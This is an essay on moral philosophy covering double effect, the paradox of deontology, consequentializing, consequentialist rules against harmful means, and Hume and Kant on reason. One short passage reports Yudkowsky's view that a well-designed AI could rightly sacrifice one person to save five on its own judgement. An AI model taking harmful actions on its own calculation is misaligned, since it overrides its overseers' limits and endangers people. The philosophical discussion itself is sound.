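According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would not be. The entry traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued against Augustine that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if she intends only to save her own life. Later Catholic writers required that the act not be wrong in itself, that the agent not intend the harm, that the harm not be the means to the good effect, and that the good effect be important enough to outweigh the harm.

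In Switch, the bystander foresees that the man will die, but his death does nothing to save the five. In Footbridge, the pusher saves the five by making the trolley hit the man. The doctrine therefore gives the usual verdict in both cases. But the pusher could say that she doesn't intend his death either, since she needs only his body in front of the trolley and would be delighted if he survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn's solution was to ask whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something she foresees will harm him, as the pusher does even if she hopes he survives.

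Quinn's version makes Loop harder to explain, since the person who turns the trolley there also needs the man to be in its way.

| | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common verdict | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Count deaths only | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Never use people without their consent | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never kill | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
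| Double effect | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

No principle in the table matches the common verdicts on all three cases. Frances Kamm tried to supply one that does by distinguishing what an agent does *in order* to bring about an effect from what the agent does *because* the effect will occur. She argued that the bystander in Loop turns the trolley in order to remove the threat facing the five. The bystander does this because the man will stop the trolley from coming round again, but not in order to hit him. The distinction is so fine that one may wonder whether the verdict on Loop is worth defending. The verdict on Switch is also disputed. In 2008 Thomson argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley there, roughly because people who would not give up their own lives for the five may not sacrifice a stranger's.

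### Scanlon's and Thomson's doubts about intention

T. M. Scanlon found double effect immediately appealing but came to reject it. His reasons, given in *Intention and Permissibility*, are that nobody has satisfactorily explained why it should matter morally whether an agent intends a consequence or only foresees it, and that the distinction seems to give the wrong answer in cases such as Loop.

Thomson's objection concerns the advice we would give a pilot who has orders to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may. It would be very odd to reply that it depends on his intentions, so that he may drop the bombs if he means to destroy the factory but not if he means to terrify the enemy by killing the children. The bombs will do the same damage either way, and he would have to examine his own intentions to answer a question about the bombing.

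Scanlon's explanation is that people confuse whether an act is permissible with what it reveals about the agent. Destroying an enemy factory can justify an exception to the rule against killing, but frightening the population can't. The pilot therefore has to consider what the raid will achieve. If he bombs the factory because he hates the children, we can condemn him without concluding that he shouldn't have bombed it. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks Scanlon may underrate the doctrine's usefulness in particular dilemmas, but accepts his separation of an act's permissibility from its meaning and from blame as a workable alternative.

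A defender of double effect can answer that an intention is also a plan, and different plans lead people to do different things next. If the hospital moves overnight, the pilot who wants to terrify the enemy will go after it at its new location. This gives us a reason to tell him not to adopt that plan. It doesn't show that a single raid on the factory is wrong because of what he would have done if the hospital had moved, so Thomson's objection still seems to hold.

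If she and Scanlon are right, the first premise of the argument against consequentialism needs a different defence. Harming someone as a means might still be wrong because of the part the victim plays in the rescue, which a bystander could observe without knowing anyone's intentions. Kant's rule and Nozick's constraints can both be stated in terms of the victim's part.

### The paradox of deontology

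In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked why, if violations are so bad, we may not commit one to prevent five. Every version of the objection has to answer this question. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case in which one person's lie, injury or killing would set off events that stop two other people from doing the same. Most people think the act would still be wrong. Scheffler thought that any feature a deontologist might cite to explain this, such as the victim's suffering or the insult to his dignity, would also be present in the other violations, and so would be a reason to want fewer of them. He defended the permission to do less good than we could, but he could find no good rationale for constraints against such acts.

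Nozick had asked the same question in 1974 and answered that respecting rights need not mean aiming for fewer violations. Someone who keeps a friend's secret, for example, isn't trying to maximize the number of secrets that people keep. But this answer describes a constraint without justifying it, and Scheffler wanted to know why anyone should treat rights that way.

Kamm's answer starts from people's moral status. Suppose that five murders will happen unless Ana kills one man. If morality permits her to kill him, it also permits killing anyone else, including the five, when that would prevent more murders. If morality forbids it, the five may still die, but their murderers will have wronged people whom nobody was entitled to kill. In Kamm's terms, people are more *inviolable* in the second case, even if more of them die. Inviolability depends on what others are permitted to do to a person,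 so Ana can't increase it by killing someone.

Critics such as Shelly Kagan point out that people could have another kind of high status, which we could call *saveability*. If Ana may kill one to save five, people matter so much that others must go to great lengths to rescue them. A constraint against killing the one lowers this status, so Kamm needs a reason to think that inviolability is more important than saveability. It is also odd to argue that a constraint exists because it would be good for people to have the status it gives them, since this is a reason to hope that the constraint exists but isn't evidence that it does.

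*Killing, letting die, and normative inertia* (Henning, 2025) tries to avoid Scheffler's challenge by starting with equal numbers. A trolley is about to kill one person, and you could turn it onto a side track where it would kill one other. Henning thinks turning it would be wrong, even though you would not be using anyone or intending anyone's death. He thinks it would be equally wrong if a villain had started the trolley, even if you were that villain and had since changed your mind. Most deontologists look for something that makes killing worse than letting die. Henning instead proposes that turning the trolley is wrong because it is *no better* than letting it continue. He argues that rational agents avoid endless deliberation by changing course only for an improvement. Turning the trolley would therefore mean treating the second person's death as an improvement on the first's, and so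 wrongly treating the second person's life as worth less.

The argument explains the equal case without assuming that killing is especially bad. But if one death is better than five, pushing the man in Footbridge is an improvement, and the rule about changing course doesn't forbid it. Henning also accepts that his argument doesn't show that letting poor people in other countries die is generally less bad than killing them.

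Constraints can also conflict with what would help everyone. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) argues that two acts can each be wrong even though doing both is permissible. In its example, two prisoners are being tortured. Turning one dial raises the first prisoner's pain by one unit and lowers the second's by two. Turning another dial raises the second prisoner's pain by one unit and lowers the first's by two. A constraint against harming one person for a greater benefit to another seems to forbid turning either dial, but turning both leaves each prisoner with one unit less pain. A deontologist could judge the two turns as a single plan that benefits both prisoners, but then whether someone may turn the first dial depends on whether she will turn the second.

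In a blog post, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) revives a similar argument by Kacper Kowalczyk. Three people are locked in suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the track below, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three, so all three have reason to want it. Yet if the bystander opened the suitcases first, the usual verdict on Footbridge would forbid the push, whoever turned out to be on the bridge. Learning who was there would change the verdict, even though she already knew it was one of the three. A deontologist can reply that once people know their positions, the person on the bridge has a complaint he didn't have before. This seems right, but it means the bystander can lose permission to save two people by learning something she could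 have chosen not to learn.

### What a bystander should prefer

Bruns (2021), a doctoral thesis on constraints, asks whether the puzzle is about what people should care about, aim at, prefer or value. Much of the recent argument concerns preference. Philosophers had generally assumed that constraints are agent-relative, so that Ana should be especially concerned that she herself does not kill. In "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018), Kieran Setiya pointed out that ordinary morality doesn't fit this assumption. If Ana should not kill one person to save five, a stranger who hears about the case should also hope that she doesn't.

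Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that we should do whichever available act has the consequences we should prefer, and that those preferences should be agent-neutral. If everyone should prefer that nobody kill one person to prevent five killings, then a consequentialist in this sense must not kill the one. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, reply that his proposal fails to capture some features of constraints. They argue that, in a case they discuss, the agent's neutral reason for her preference derives from a reason that is hers in particular.

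Richard Yetter Chappell (2017), in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, accepts Setiya's description of common sense but thinks it leads to absurd rankings, in which a killing must be worse the more harm it prevents. Suppose an ordinary killing has a badness of 1. Killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings must then have a badness of more than 5, or a bystander should welcome it. Killing one person to prevent five killings of this second kind must have a badness of more than 25, and killing one to prevent five of those must have a badness of more than 125.

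Setiya answers that when only another killing could save the five, the situation is already about as bad as five killings, so the new death just makes it worse. In a comment on Chappell's post, he also denies that the badness of an outcome is the sum of the badness of its parts, and Moore would have agreed with him on that. But if someone found a harmless way to save the five, we would think the situation had greatly improved, so it is hard to believe that most of the damage was done before anyone died.

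Chappell developed a more precise argument in a paper called *Preference and Prevention*. Chappell, in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, summarizes the paper. He calls a deontology *robust* if bystanders should, in general, want other people to respect constraints. It is *quiet* if constraints give reasons only to the agent, so that a bystander may hope that someone else breaks one for the greater good. Four outcomes make trouble for the robust view:

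- **Five Killings.** The protagonist does nothing, and five murderers each kill someone.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five.** The protagonist kills a sixth person and so prevents the five murders.
- **Failed Prevention.** The protagonist kills the sixth person for the same reason, but the five murders happen anyway.
- **Six Killings.** Six people die in ordinary murders.

A robust deontologist prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But once the protagonist has killed the sixth person, everyone should hope very strongly that the rescue works, because success means five fewer murders than failure. This preference for One Killing to Prevent Five over Failed Prevention should be stronger than the preference for avoiding one murder. Failed Prevention is also at least as good as Six Killings, since a misguided attempt to save people doesn't seem worse than an ordinary murder. It follows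 that Five Killings is better than Six Killings by more than one murder, which contradicts the fact that they differ by exactly one murder.

If each ordinary murder counts as −1, Five Killings is worth −5 and Six Killings −6. The robust deontologist has to put One Killing to Prevent Five below −5, while Failed Prevention can't be lower than −6. That leaves a gap of less than 1 between a successful rescue and a failed one, although the successful one saves five lives. Chappell's proof compares only the strength of preferences, so it doesn't depend on adding up deaths. It also works if neutral bystanders are only permitted, not required, to prefer Five Killings.

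A robust deontologist could say that Failed Prevention is worse than six ordinary murders, but she would then have to explain why trying to save five people makes a murder so much worse than committing it for money. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that almost every deontologist who gave him feedback, including every critical referee, instead ended up endorsing the quiet view, and that one journal considered the result too obvious to be interesting.

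The quiet view is consistent but uncomfortable. A quiet deontologist who thinks the dignity of the man on the footbridge forbids using him must also hope that a passing utilitarian will push him. Chappell adds that quiet deontologists should want other people to follow a different morality, and should stop campaigning against consequentialism. A commenter on his summary replied that real cases in which breaking a constraint does more good are rare and hard to recognize, so a quiet deontologist might reasonably want people in general to believe in constraints. Chappell broadly agreed, though he doubted that this is why most deontologists are hostile to utilitarianism.

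Hurley's more radical book, *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, questions the assumption that every action aims at bringing about some state of affairs. According to the *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), the book implies that one must either abandon this standard theory of action or accept consequentialism. If Hurley is right, deontologists should reject the assumption behind Scheffler's question that a reason not to kill is a reason to bring about a world with less killing. But this does not settle what a bystander should hope for, since the bystander isn't acting and may still prefer one outcome to another.

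### Restating moral theories as rankings of outcomes

A consequentialist could also accept the objector's verdicts and deny that they count against consequentialism. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that we can *consequentialize* other moral theories. To do this, we rank outcomes that contain what a theory forbids low enough that the permitted act always has the best outcome.

An ordinary constraint shows why the ranking has to differ from person to person. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are each in a position to tell a lie that would stop the other two from lying. Let A be the outcome in which only Ana lies, BC the outcome in which Ben and Cal lie, and so on. A constraint against lying forbids Ana to lie even to prevent two lies, so BC must rank above A. For the same reason, AC must rank above B, and AB above C. But an extra lie presumably makes an outcome worse, so A is better than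 AB, C is better than AC, and B is better than BC. With ">" for "is better than", these rankings give

BC > A > AB > C > AC > B > BC.

BC would be better than itself, so no single ranking works. The circle disappears if each person has a separate ranking. Ana's ranking puts every outcome in which she lies below every outcome in which she doesn't, and Ben's and Cal's rankings do the same for their own lies. If Ana must not lie today even to prevent herself from lying twice tomorrow, her ranking must also change from one day to the next.

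Some philosophers resist this conclusion. A single ranking can avoid the circle if it counts a lie that prevents other lies as a much worse kind of lie. Setiya and Tom Dougherty have defended neutral accounts of constraints. *Consequentializing Constraints* mentions one version, on which everyone should give priority to minimizing the promises people break *in order to* prevent other broken promises. But breaking one such promise to prevent two more would serve that aim, and blocking this would require a further priority, as in Chappell's argument about badness that iterates. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, suggests that a neutral theory can include constraints if it evaluates outcomes as the agent thinks of them in the first person, as "I lie" and not "Ana lies". This keeps the theory neutral in name, but puts the agent's standpoint back into the evaluation.

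Some moral theories can't be restated as forms of consequentialism, even if each person has a separate ranking. In "Consequentialize This" (2011), Campbell Brown argued that consequentialism has content that other theories can contradict. He divided it into three conditions, which he called agent-neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance. Some moral theories hold that a person can face a dilemma in which everything she could do is wrong. But any ranking of a finite number of options has at least one at the top, and maximizing consequentialism makes that option right, so no ranking can make every option wrong.

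Whether an act is permissible may also depend on the alternatives. Joe Horton describes someone who can save children from a collapsing building only by losing his arms. If he can save just one child, many people think he may either do it or stay outside. If he could save two by making the same sacrifice, he may still stay outside or save both, but saving only one seems wrong. In a maximizing theory, saving one and staying outside must rank equally in the first case, but saving one must rank lower in the second. A consequentializer can reply that saving one child while leaving another to die for no reason is a different outcome from saving the only child he could. This removes the inconsistency, but if outcomes may include whatever else the agent could have done, a consequentializer can make the ranking fit almost any moral judgment, and it then explains very little.

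Chappell (2017), in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction*, therefore thinks that whether a theory is consequentialist depends on its order of explanation. A consequentialist derives what we should do from which outcomes we should prefer, while a deontologist may agree that everyone should prefer Ana not to kill but explains this by the wrongness of killing. To test the two explanations, Chappell imagines that lightning knocks the man off the bridge and his fall stops the trolley. One person dies instead of five, and nobody has wronged anyone. If this is better than five deaths, the push can't be so undesirable just because it saves the five by means of the man's death. Chappell concludes that people rank the push low because they already think it wrong.

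Setiya replies that it should matter to our preferences whether lightning or a person kills the man, and that this need not be because we have already judged the push wrong. The features of the push that give the bystander a reason not to do it could also give everyone else a reason to hope she doesn't, with neither reason explaining the other. If so, someone can hope she doesn't push without relying on a theory of right action or of which outcomes are best.

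## Why consequentialists often keep rules against harmful means

In Footbridge, the bystander knows that pushing the man will save the five and that nothing else will. Outside thought experiments, people tempted to lie, steal or kill for a good cause seldom know this much, and are often wrong about what they think they know. Most consequentialists therefore recommend firm rules against harmful means, even though they deny that breaking such a rule is wrong in itself.

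Consequentialists can consistently keep rules against harmful means because a *criterion of rightness* is different from a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who reject utilitarianism as impractical confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to investing. An investment's total return determines how good it is, but someone who buys an index fund may do better than someone who keeps looking for the share with the highest return. Likewise, the right act may be the one with the best consequences, but people who try to calculate which act that is will often choose a worse one.

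### Mill's almanac and Hare's archangel

Some of Mill's critics complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered that people have had the whole of human history to learn what murder and theft do. He compared ordinary moral rules, which he called "secondary principles", to the Nautical Almanac, the tables that sailors use to navigate by the stars and take to sea already calculated. He thought later generations could improve these rules, and that people need to consult the principle of utility itself only when secondary principles conflict.

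The almanac comparison justifies rules as a way to save time. Mill's remarks on lying give a reason to keep a rule even when there is time to work out the consequences. A lie may get someone out of an awkward moment, but it also weakens the liar's habit of truthfulness and other people's trust in what anyone says. Mill allowed exceptions, such as keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill, but he wanted people to acknowledge them openly and define their limits so that they would not spread.

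In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick recognized that utilitarians and their opponents usually agree on rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises, and argue about the exceptions. He also held that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at.

R. M. Hare turned these ideas into a theory of two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned so thoroughly that they feel guilty about breaking them. At the critical level, they work out consequences in order to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel who knows every relevant fact, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself. The archangel can work out the best act every time, so he needs no rules. Human beings can't, so Hare advised them to do critical thinking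 in calm moments and rely on their principles under pressure. On his view, most people recoil from pushing the man in Footbridge because they learned their principles for ordinary life, where killing a bystander hardly ever saves anyone.

How much people need rules therefore depends on how far they fall short of the archangel. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, describes several ways they do. They often don't know all their options, or how likely each result is, and finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Someone who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles, and walks to work in the meantime, loses more than he could gain by choosing the better one. People also make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and they underestimate the harm their own plans do to others. If everyone stole or broke promises whenever they convinced themselves it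 was for the best, and everyone knew this, people would put much of their effort into protecting themselves.

### Yudkowsky on seizing power

Bias is more dangerous than ignorance because it mostly errs in one direction, while ignorance can make a harmful means look either better or worse than it is. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves once they have it. On this account, a young revolutionary feels righteous because ancestors who felt that way, and benefited from it, left more descendants. His belief that seizing power is altruistic is therefore poor evidence that it would help anyone else.

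Yudkowsky compares such a mind to a computer running on "corrupted hardware". He recommends a rule against cheating to seize power even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating seemed to benefit the tribe, would-be rulers would reply that in their case it really would.

The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky's post offers no data for it. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that people approve of harmful means too often when they stand to gain, whatever the cause. He also describes imaginary creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm that their self-serving acts do to others. They would need a rule that the ends do not *prohibit* the means, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. On this account, the rule against harmful means has authority only because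 it corrects a known error.

### How good an agent's judgement would have to be

Suppose that the director of a charity faces 100 cases over her career in which some harmful means is tempting. In one of them it would really help, with a gain of 50. In the other 99 it would do harm, with a loss of 20 each time. She recognizes the good case 90% of the time, and she wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. If she decides case by case, her expected result is

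0.9 × 50 − 0.05 × 99 × 20 = 45 − 99 = −54.

If she never uses harmful means, her result is 0. The rule is better, although it makes her miss the one case in which breaking it would have been right.

Only one of the 100 cases is good, so even with a 5% error rate she approves more bad cases than good ones. On average she approves 0.9 good cases and 4.95 bad ones, which means that when she feels sure a harmful means is justified, she is right only about 15% of the time. With a gain of 50 from each good case she approves and a loss of 20 from each bad one, she would have to be right about 29% of the time to break even.

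If she wrongly approves only 1% of the bad cases, the calculation becomes 45 − 19.8 = 25.2, and her own judgement does better than the rule. The break-even error rate is 45 ÷ (99 × 20), or about 2.3%.

| Share of bad cases she approves | Expected result without the rule | How often she is right when she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −54 | 15% |
| 2.3% | about 0 | 29% |
| 1% | 25 | 48% |
| 0% | 45 | 100% |

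The result also depends on how often the means really helps. If it helped in five of the 100 cases, she would gain 225 and lose 95 even at a 5% error rate, so she should decide case by case. The argument for a rule is therefore much stronger with murder, which almost never helps, than with small lies to spare people's feelings.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Hooker compares two decision procedures. One leads to 990 of the best possible acts and ten disastrous ones, and the other leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly less than the best. The second could easily do more good. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, likewise notes that the balance of gains and losses counts, not how often people act rightly. Suppose that one in fifty of the director's mistakes costs 2,000 instead of 20. Her average loss per mistake is then almost 60, and even at a 1% error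 rate she can expect 45 − 59 = −14.

Even if the director knew her own error rate, she would do better to commit to a rule before a case comes up. In principle, she could refuse each time by remembering that she is right only 15% of the times she feels convinced. Refusing would then have the higher expected value in every case, and a consequentialist who judges acts by their expected value could say that she acts rightly whenever she keeps the rule. But biased people readily apply such statistics to others and not to themselves, so the director will tend to think that the case in front of her is different.

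### When judgement improves

This defence of rules gets weaker as the director's judgement improves. An archangel who faced the same 100 cases would use the harmful means once, gain 50, and have no reason to regret it. Yudkowsky accepts this. He would not push someone in front of a train himself, but he thinks a well-designed AI without the human weakness for power could be right to sacrifice one person to save five if it had no better alternative.

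Better general reasoning may not reduce mistakes of this kind, though. Someone who is good at finding means to her ends may be equally good at justifying what she already wants to do. Yudkowsky thinks power would not corrupt a well-designed AI, because he regards the tendency to be corrupted by power as a specific biological adaptation. A commenter on the post asked whether the tendency might instead come from general competitive pressures, which would also affect AIs that compete with one another.

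Other people can also exploit an agent who is willing to make exceptions. Suppose the director wrongly approves only 1% of ordinary bad cases, but a rival invents ten more to deceive her, and she falls for half of them. This loses her another 100, lowering her expected result from about 25 to about −75. If everyone knew that no argument would make her break the rule, the rival would have no reason to invent such cases.

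Even a perfect judge has a reason to keep rules, because other people can't see how good her judgement is and may not trust her if she makes exceptions. If they refuse to cooperate with anyone who makes exceptions, and their cooperation is worth 60 to the charity, a gain of 50 from breaking a rule doesn't make up for the loss. Yudkowsky makes the related qualification that a single AI in a human society would have to consider what people might learn from its example.

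### One thought too many

Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. The charity's donors could feel the same about the director. They would like her not to consider cheating them at all, and they may not be reassured to hear that she considered it and decided against it because of her error rate.

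Railton replies that consequentialists need not think in this way. He distinguishes *subjective* consequentialism, which tells people to work out the best act each time they choose, from *objective* consequentialism, which only says what makes an act right. A *sophisticated consequentialist* wants to lead the life that does the most good and will use whatever way of thinking serves that aim. Railton compares him to a tennis player who was so obsessed with winning that he played badly, and who starts to win more when he learns to become absorbed in the game. The player still wants to win, and doesn't hide this from himself, but he now also enjoys playing for its own sake.

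In Railton's main example, Juan's job keeps him away from his wife, Linda, every other week. One week she sounds depressed, and he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows the fare could pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, which would do more good, even counting her unhappiness and his guilt. Railton concludes that the trip is wrong but that Juan should still have the character that makes him take it. If he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime. Sidgwick had written that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what he believes will best promote happiness. Railton thinks this overlooks the possibility that the best character would sometimes lead a person to knowingly do something else. The same reasoning supports the honest director who can't bring herself to sign a deceitful letter.

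*The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that utilitarian motives already include direct concern for particular people. Someone who wants everyone to flourish wants Linda to flourish, and need not treat her as a means to increasing total well-being. This reply helps with love and friendship, but it gives less support to rules against harmful means, because the bystander on the footbridge can care directly about the large man and each of the five and still decide to push him.

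In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the problem. They worry about the conditions that govern Juan's commitment as well as what goes through his mind. Juan would seek a different sort of life if he stopped thinking his current one was morally defensible. Railton had said that a commitment can depend on something without being expendable, and that many good relationships depend on each person's moral character. This is a fair reply about marriage, since few people want a spouse who would stay however much staying harmed others. It is less comforting to a donor, who may not want the director's honesty to depend on whether honesty does the most good.

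### A theory that may have to hide itself

Sidgwick saw that a careful person might be right to make an exception in secret, even though teaching people that they may make it would be harmful. He concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret", in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006). To use the director's figures, if people with an error rate of 1% announced that they were free to break the rule, many people with an error rate of 5% would think that they were free to break it too.

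Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests an elite with one morality for itself and another for its subjects. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick. They accept that, under consequentialism, it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public. They add that this helps explain why we may have reason to accept the theory even if we disapprove of some of its implications.

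Railton takes the point further by imagining a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. But the demon would not make consequentialism false, because a theory can be true even if people should not believe it. Some philosophers reply that a moral theory can be true only if people can always teach it openly. Railton thinks this begs the question, since consequentialists judge all acts, including teaching a theory, by their consequences.

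His reply defends the theory's consistency but doesn't answer the donor's practical worry. A consequentialist who sincerely keeps the rule against deceit looks exactly like one who has privately allowed himself exceptions. Yudkowsky's version involves less concealment, since he publishes the reasons for the rule and addresses them to the people who have to keep it.

### Whether a rule kept because it pays is a prohibition

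Someone who believes in side constraints refuses to push the man because of what the push would do to him, whereas the director refuses to use harmful means because she is probably mistaken about their effects. If she became certain that a murder would do more good than harm, she would lose her reason for refusing. Yudkowsky says he doesn't think human prohibitions are "literally inherently nonconsequentially terminally right". A deontologist would find this justification for the rule unacceptable, because the rule would protect the victim only as long as the killer had reason to doubt his own judgment.

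Hooker instead objects to what act consequentialists must say about people who follow their advice. For example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you admit that you did. The truth annoys her, and nobody would have discovered a lie. You used the decision procedure that act consequentialists recommend, but they must still call your answer wrong because a lie would have had better consequences. They also usually hold that we should blame people only when blaming them does good, so they might have to recommend blaming someone who followed the procedure *and* did the right act. Hooker grants that this is consistent, but finds it extremely counterintuitive.

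His remedy is rule consequentialism, which makes the rules part of what determines whether an act is right. He thinks the best code would include rules against violence, theft, lying and breaking promises, and an overriding rule to prevent disasters. Under this code, lying to your boss to avoid a little tension really is wrong, but you may lie to save someone's life. Railton objects that rule consequentialists could have to follow the ideal rules even when hardly anyone else accepts them and the results are devastating. The rule about disasters seems to resolve the worst of these cases.

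Hooker's case for rules doesn't fully answer the deontologist, because it starts from people's ignorance, bias and mistrust, and the difficulty of teaching them anything more complicated. In a society of archangels without these problems, who could read one another's minds, the best code might simply be to do whatever had the best results.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made the dispute less abstract. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In a blog post that month, Chappell distinguished *naive* utilitarians, who break ordinary moral rules whenever a quick calculation favours it, from *prudent* ones, who keep the rules because they know such calculations are unreliable. He thought no serious utilitarian had ever recommended the naive approach.

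Mill's critics predicted that a utilitarian under temptation would see more utility in breaking a rule than in keeping it. Mill replied that every sane moral theory recognizes conflicting considerations and so gives people ways to cheat their own consciences. That is true, but some theories give more excuses than others, and someone who thinks fraud is wrong whatever it achieves has fewer than a utilitarian does. Utilitarians can reduce this difference by refusing to reconsider a rule when they are tempted to break it.

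Consequentialists also have to decide when it is safe to act on their own estimates of consequences. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, recommends simple maxims for everyday life and reserves the utilitarian criterion for decisions with a significant impact. Yet these decisions often involve money and power, where self-serving bias is likely to be strongest and mistakes do the most harm. A prudent utilitarian could estimate consequences when choosing which disease her charity should fight, and still refuse to consider fraud as a way to fund the work.

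## Whether reasoning can choose or correct final ends

The director of a charity can work out whether an honest appeal will do more good than a deceitful one. It is less clear that she could work out whether to care about the sick at all. If she didn't care, she might believe everything she was told about how many people are sick and how much they suffer, and still feel nothing. David Hume thought reasoning could do no more at that point, Kant thought it could, and philosophers still disagree.

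### Hume on reason and passion

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), attacks the idea that a virtuous person is someone whose reason has defeated his passions. "Passions" here include desires and aversions as well as emotions. His main argument can be put in three steps:

- Reason only discovers truths, either about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects.
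- A truth of either kind moves us only if we already care about something it concerns.
- So reason alone never moves anyone to act.

A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without a wish like that the total would not influence him. Facts about causes also influence people only through what they already want. Ana wants her father to be well, learns that an operation would cure him, and so comes to want the operation. Someone indifferent to both his health and the operation could learn the same fact without coming to want either.

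Hume infers that because reason can't move us to act by itself, it can't resist a passion either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us to act. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

People seem to resist their desires by reasoning, as when a man refuses another drink because he has to drive. Hume explains this by distinguishing calm passions from violent ones. Calm passions such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children often produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. In his account, the man's calm desire to stay alive has outweighed his craving. This explanation may well be right, but it is hard to test because Hume says we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. He can therefore suppose that one is present whenever somebody appears to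 act on reason alone.

### Whether an end can be irrational

Hume also argued, on different grounds, that no end is contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but he thought a passion represents nothing and so can't conflict with the truth. Being angry, in his view, no more refers to anything else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work, but the mistake is then in the judgement. On this view, selfishness is no more rational than self-sacrifice. Without making any mistake, someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching his finger, accept total ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort, or prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself.

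The claim that knowledge alone never motivates anyone is independent of the claim that no end is irrational. Someone could agree with Hume about the first and still think that cruelty is a mistaken end. A cruel person could then know that it was mistaken and carry on. Conversely, reasoning might sometimes produce new desires by itself even if no end is irrational.

Hume's argument about representation is weak as it stands. People are usually angry at someone about something, and a wish to see the world destroyed is about the world. His defenders can concede this and say that a desire, unlike a belief, isn't false when the world fails to match it. That is true, but a plan can be bad without being false. Hume's conclusion follows only if falsehood is the only fault reason can find, which his opponents deny.

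### Kant's imperatives

Kant divided the demands of reason into two kinds. A *hypothetical imperative* tells you what to do given some end of yours. If Ana wills her father's operation, for example, she must find the money. A *categorical imperative* applies whatever your ends are, and Kant thought that only moral imperatives are categorical. Korsgaard (1999) explains in *The Myth of Egoism* that Kant counted both rules of skill and advice about one's own happiness as hypothetical, because he thought that everyone has happiness as an end by natural necessity.

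A categorical imperative can't depend on anything a person happens to want, so Kant thought it could require only that people act on principles they could will everyone to follow. In his example, a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep fails this test. If everyone who needed money did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get his loan. Kant also held that a categorical imperative needs an end that every rational being has reason to respect, and that rational beings themselves are that end. Respecting them mostly limits what we do for our other ends, but Kant thought it also requires us to make other people's happiness one of our own ends.

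A follower of Hume will point out that the borrower can consistently want everyone else to keep their promises while he breaks his. He understands how lending works and would be sorry to see his trick become common. Kant has to say that if needing money is a reason for the borrower to lie, it is a reason for anyone in his position. Whether Kant can derive morality from reason depends heavily on this step. The borrower may reply that he only wants the money and never claimed to have a reason that holds for everyone.

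People who agree that reason identifies an ultimate end can still disagree about whether that end is a moral one. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, reads both philosophers as looking for something unconditionally good that makes other ends worth pursuing. For Kant it is a good will, and for Aristotle it is contemplation, above all of God and the heavens. Each philosopher comes close to ruling out the other's answer.

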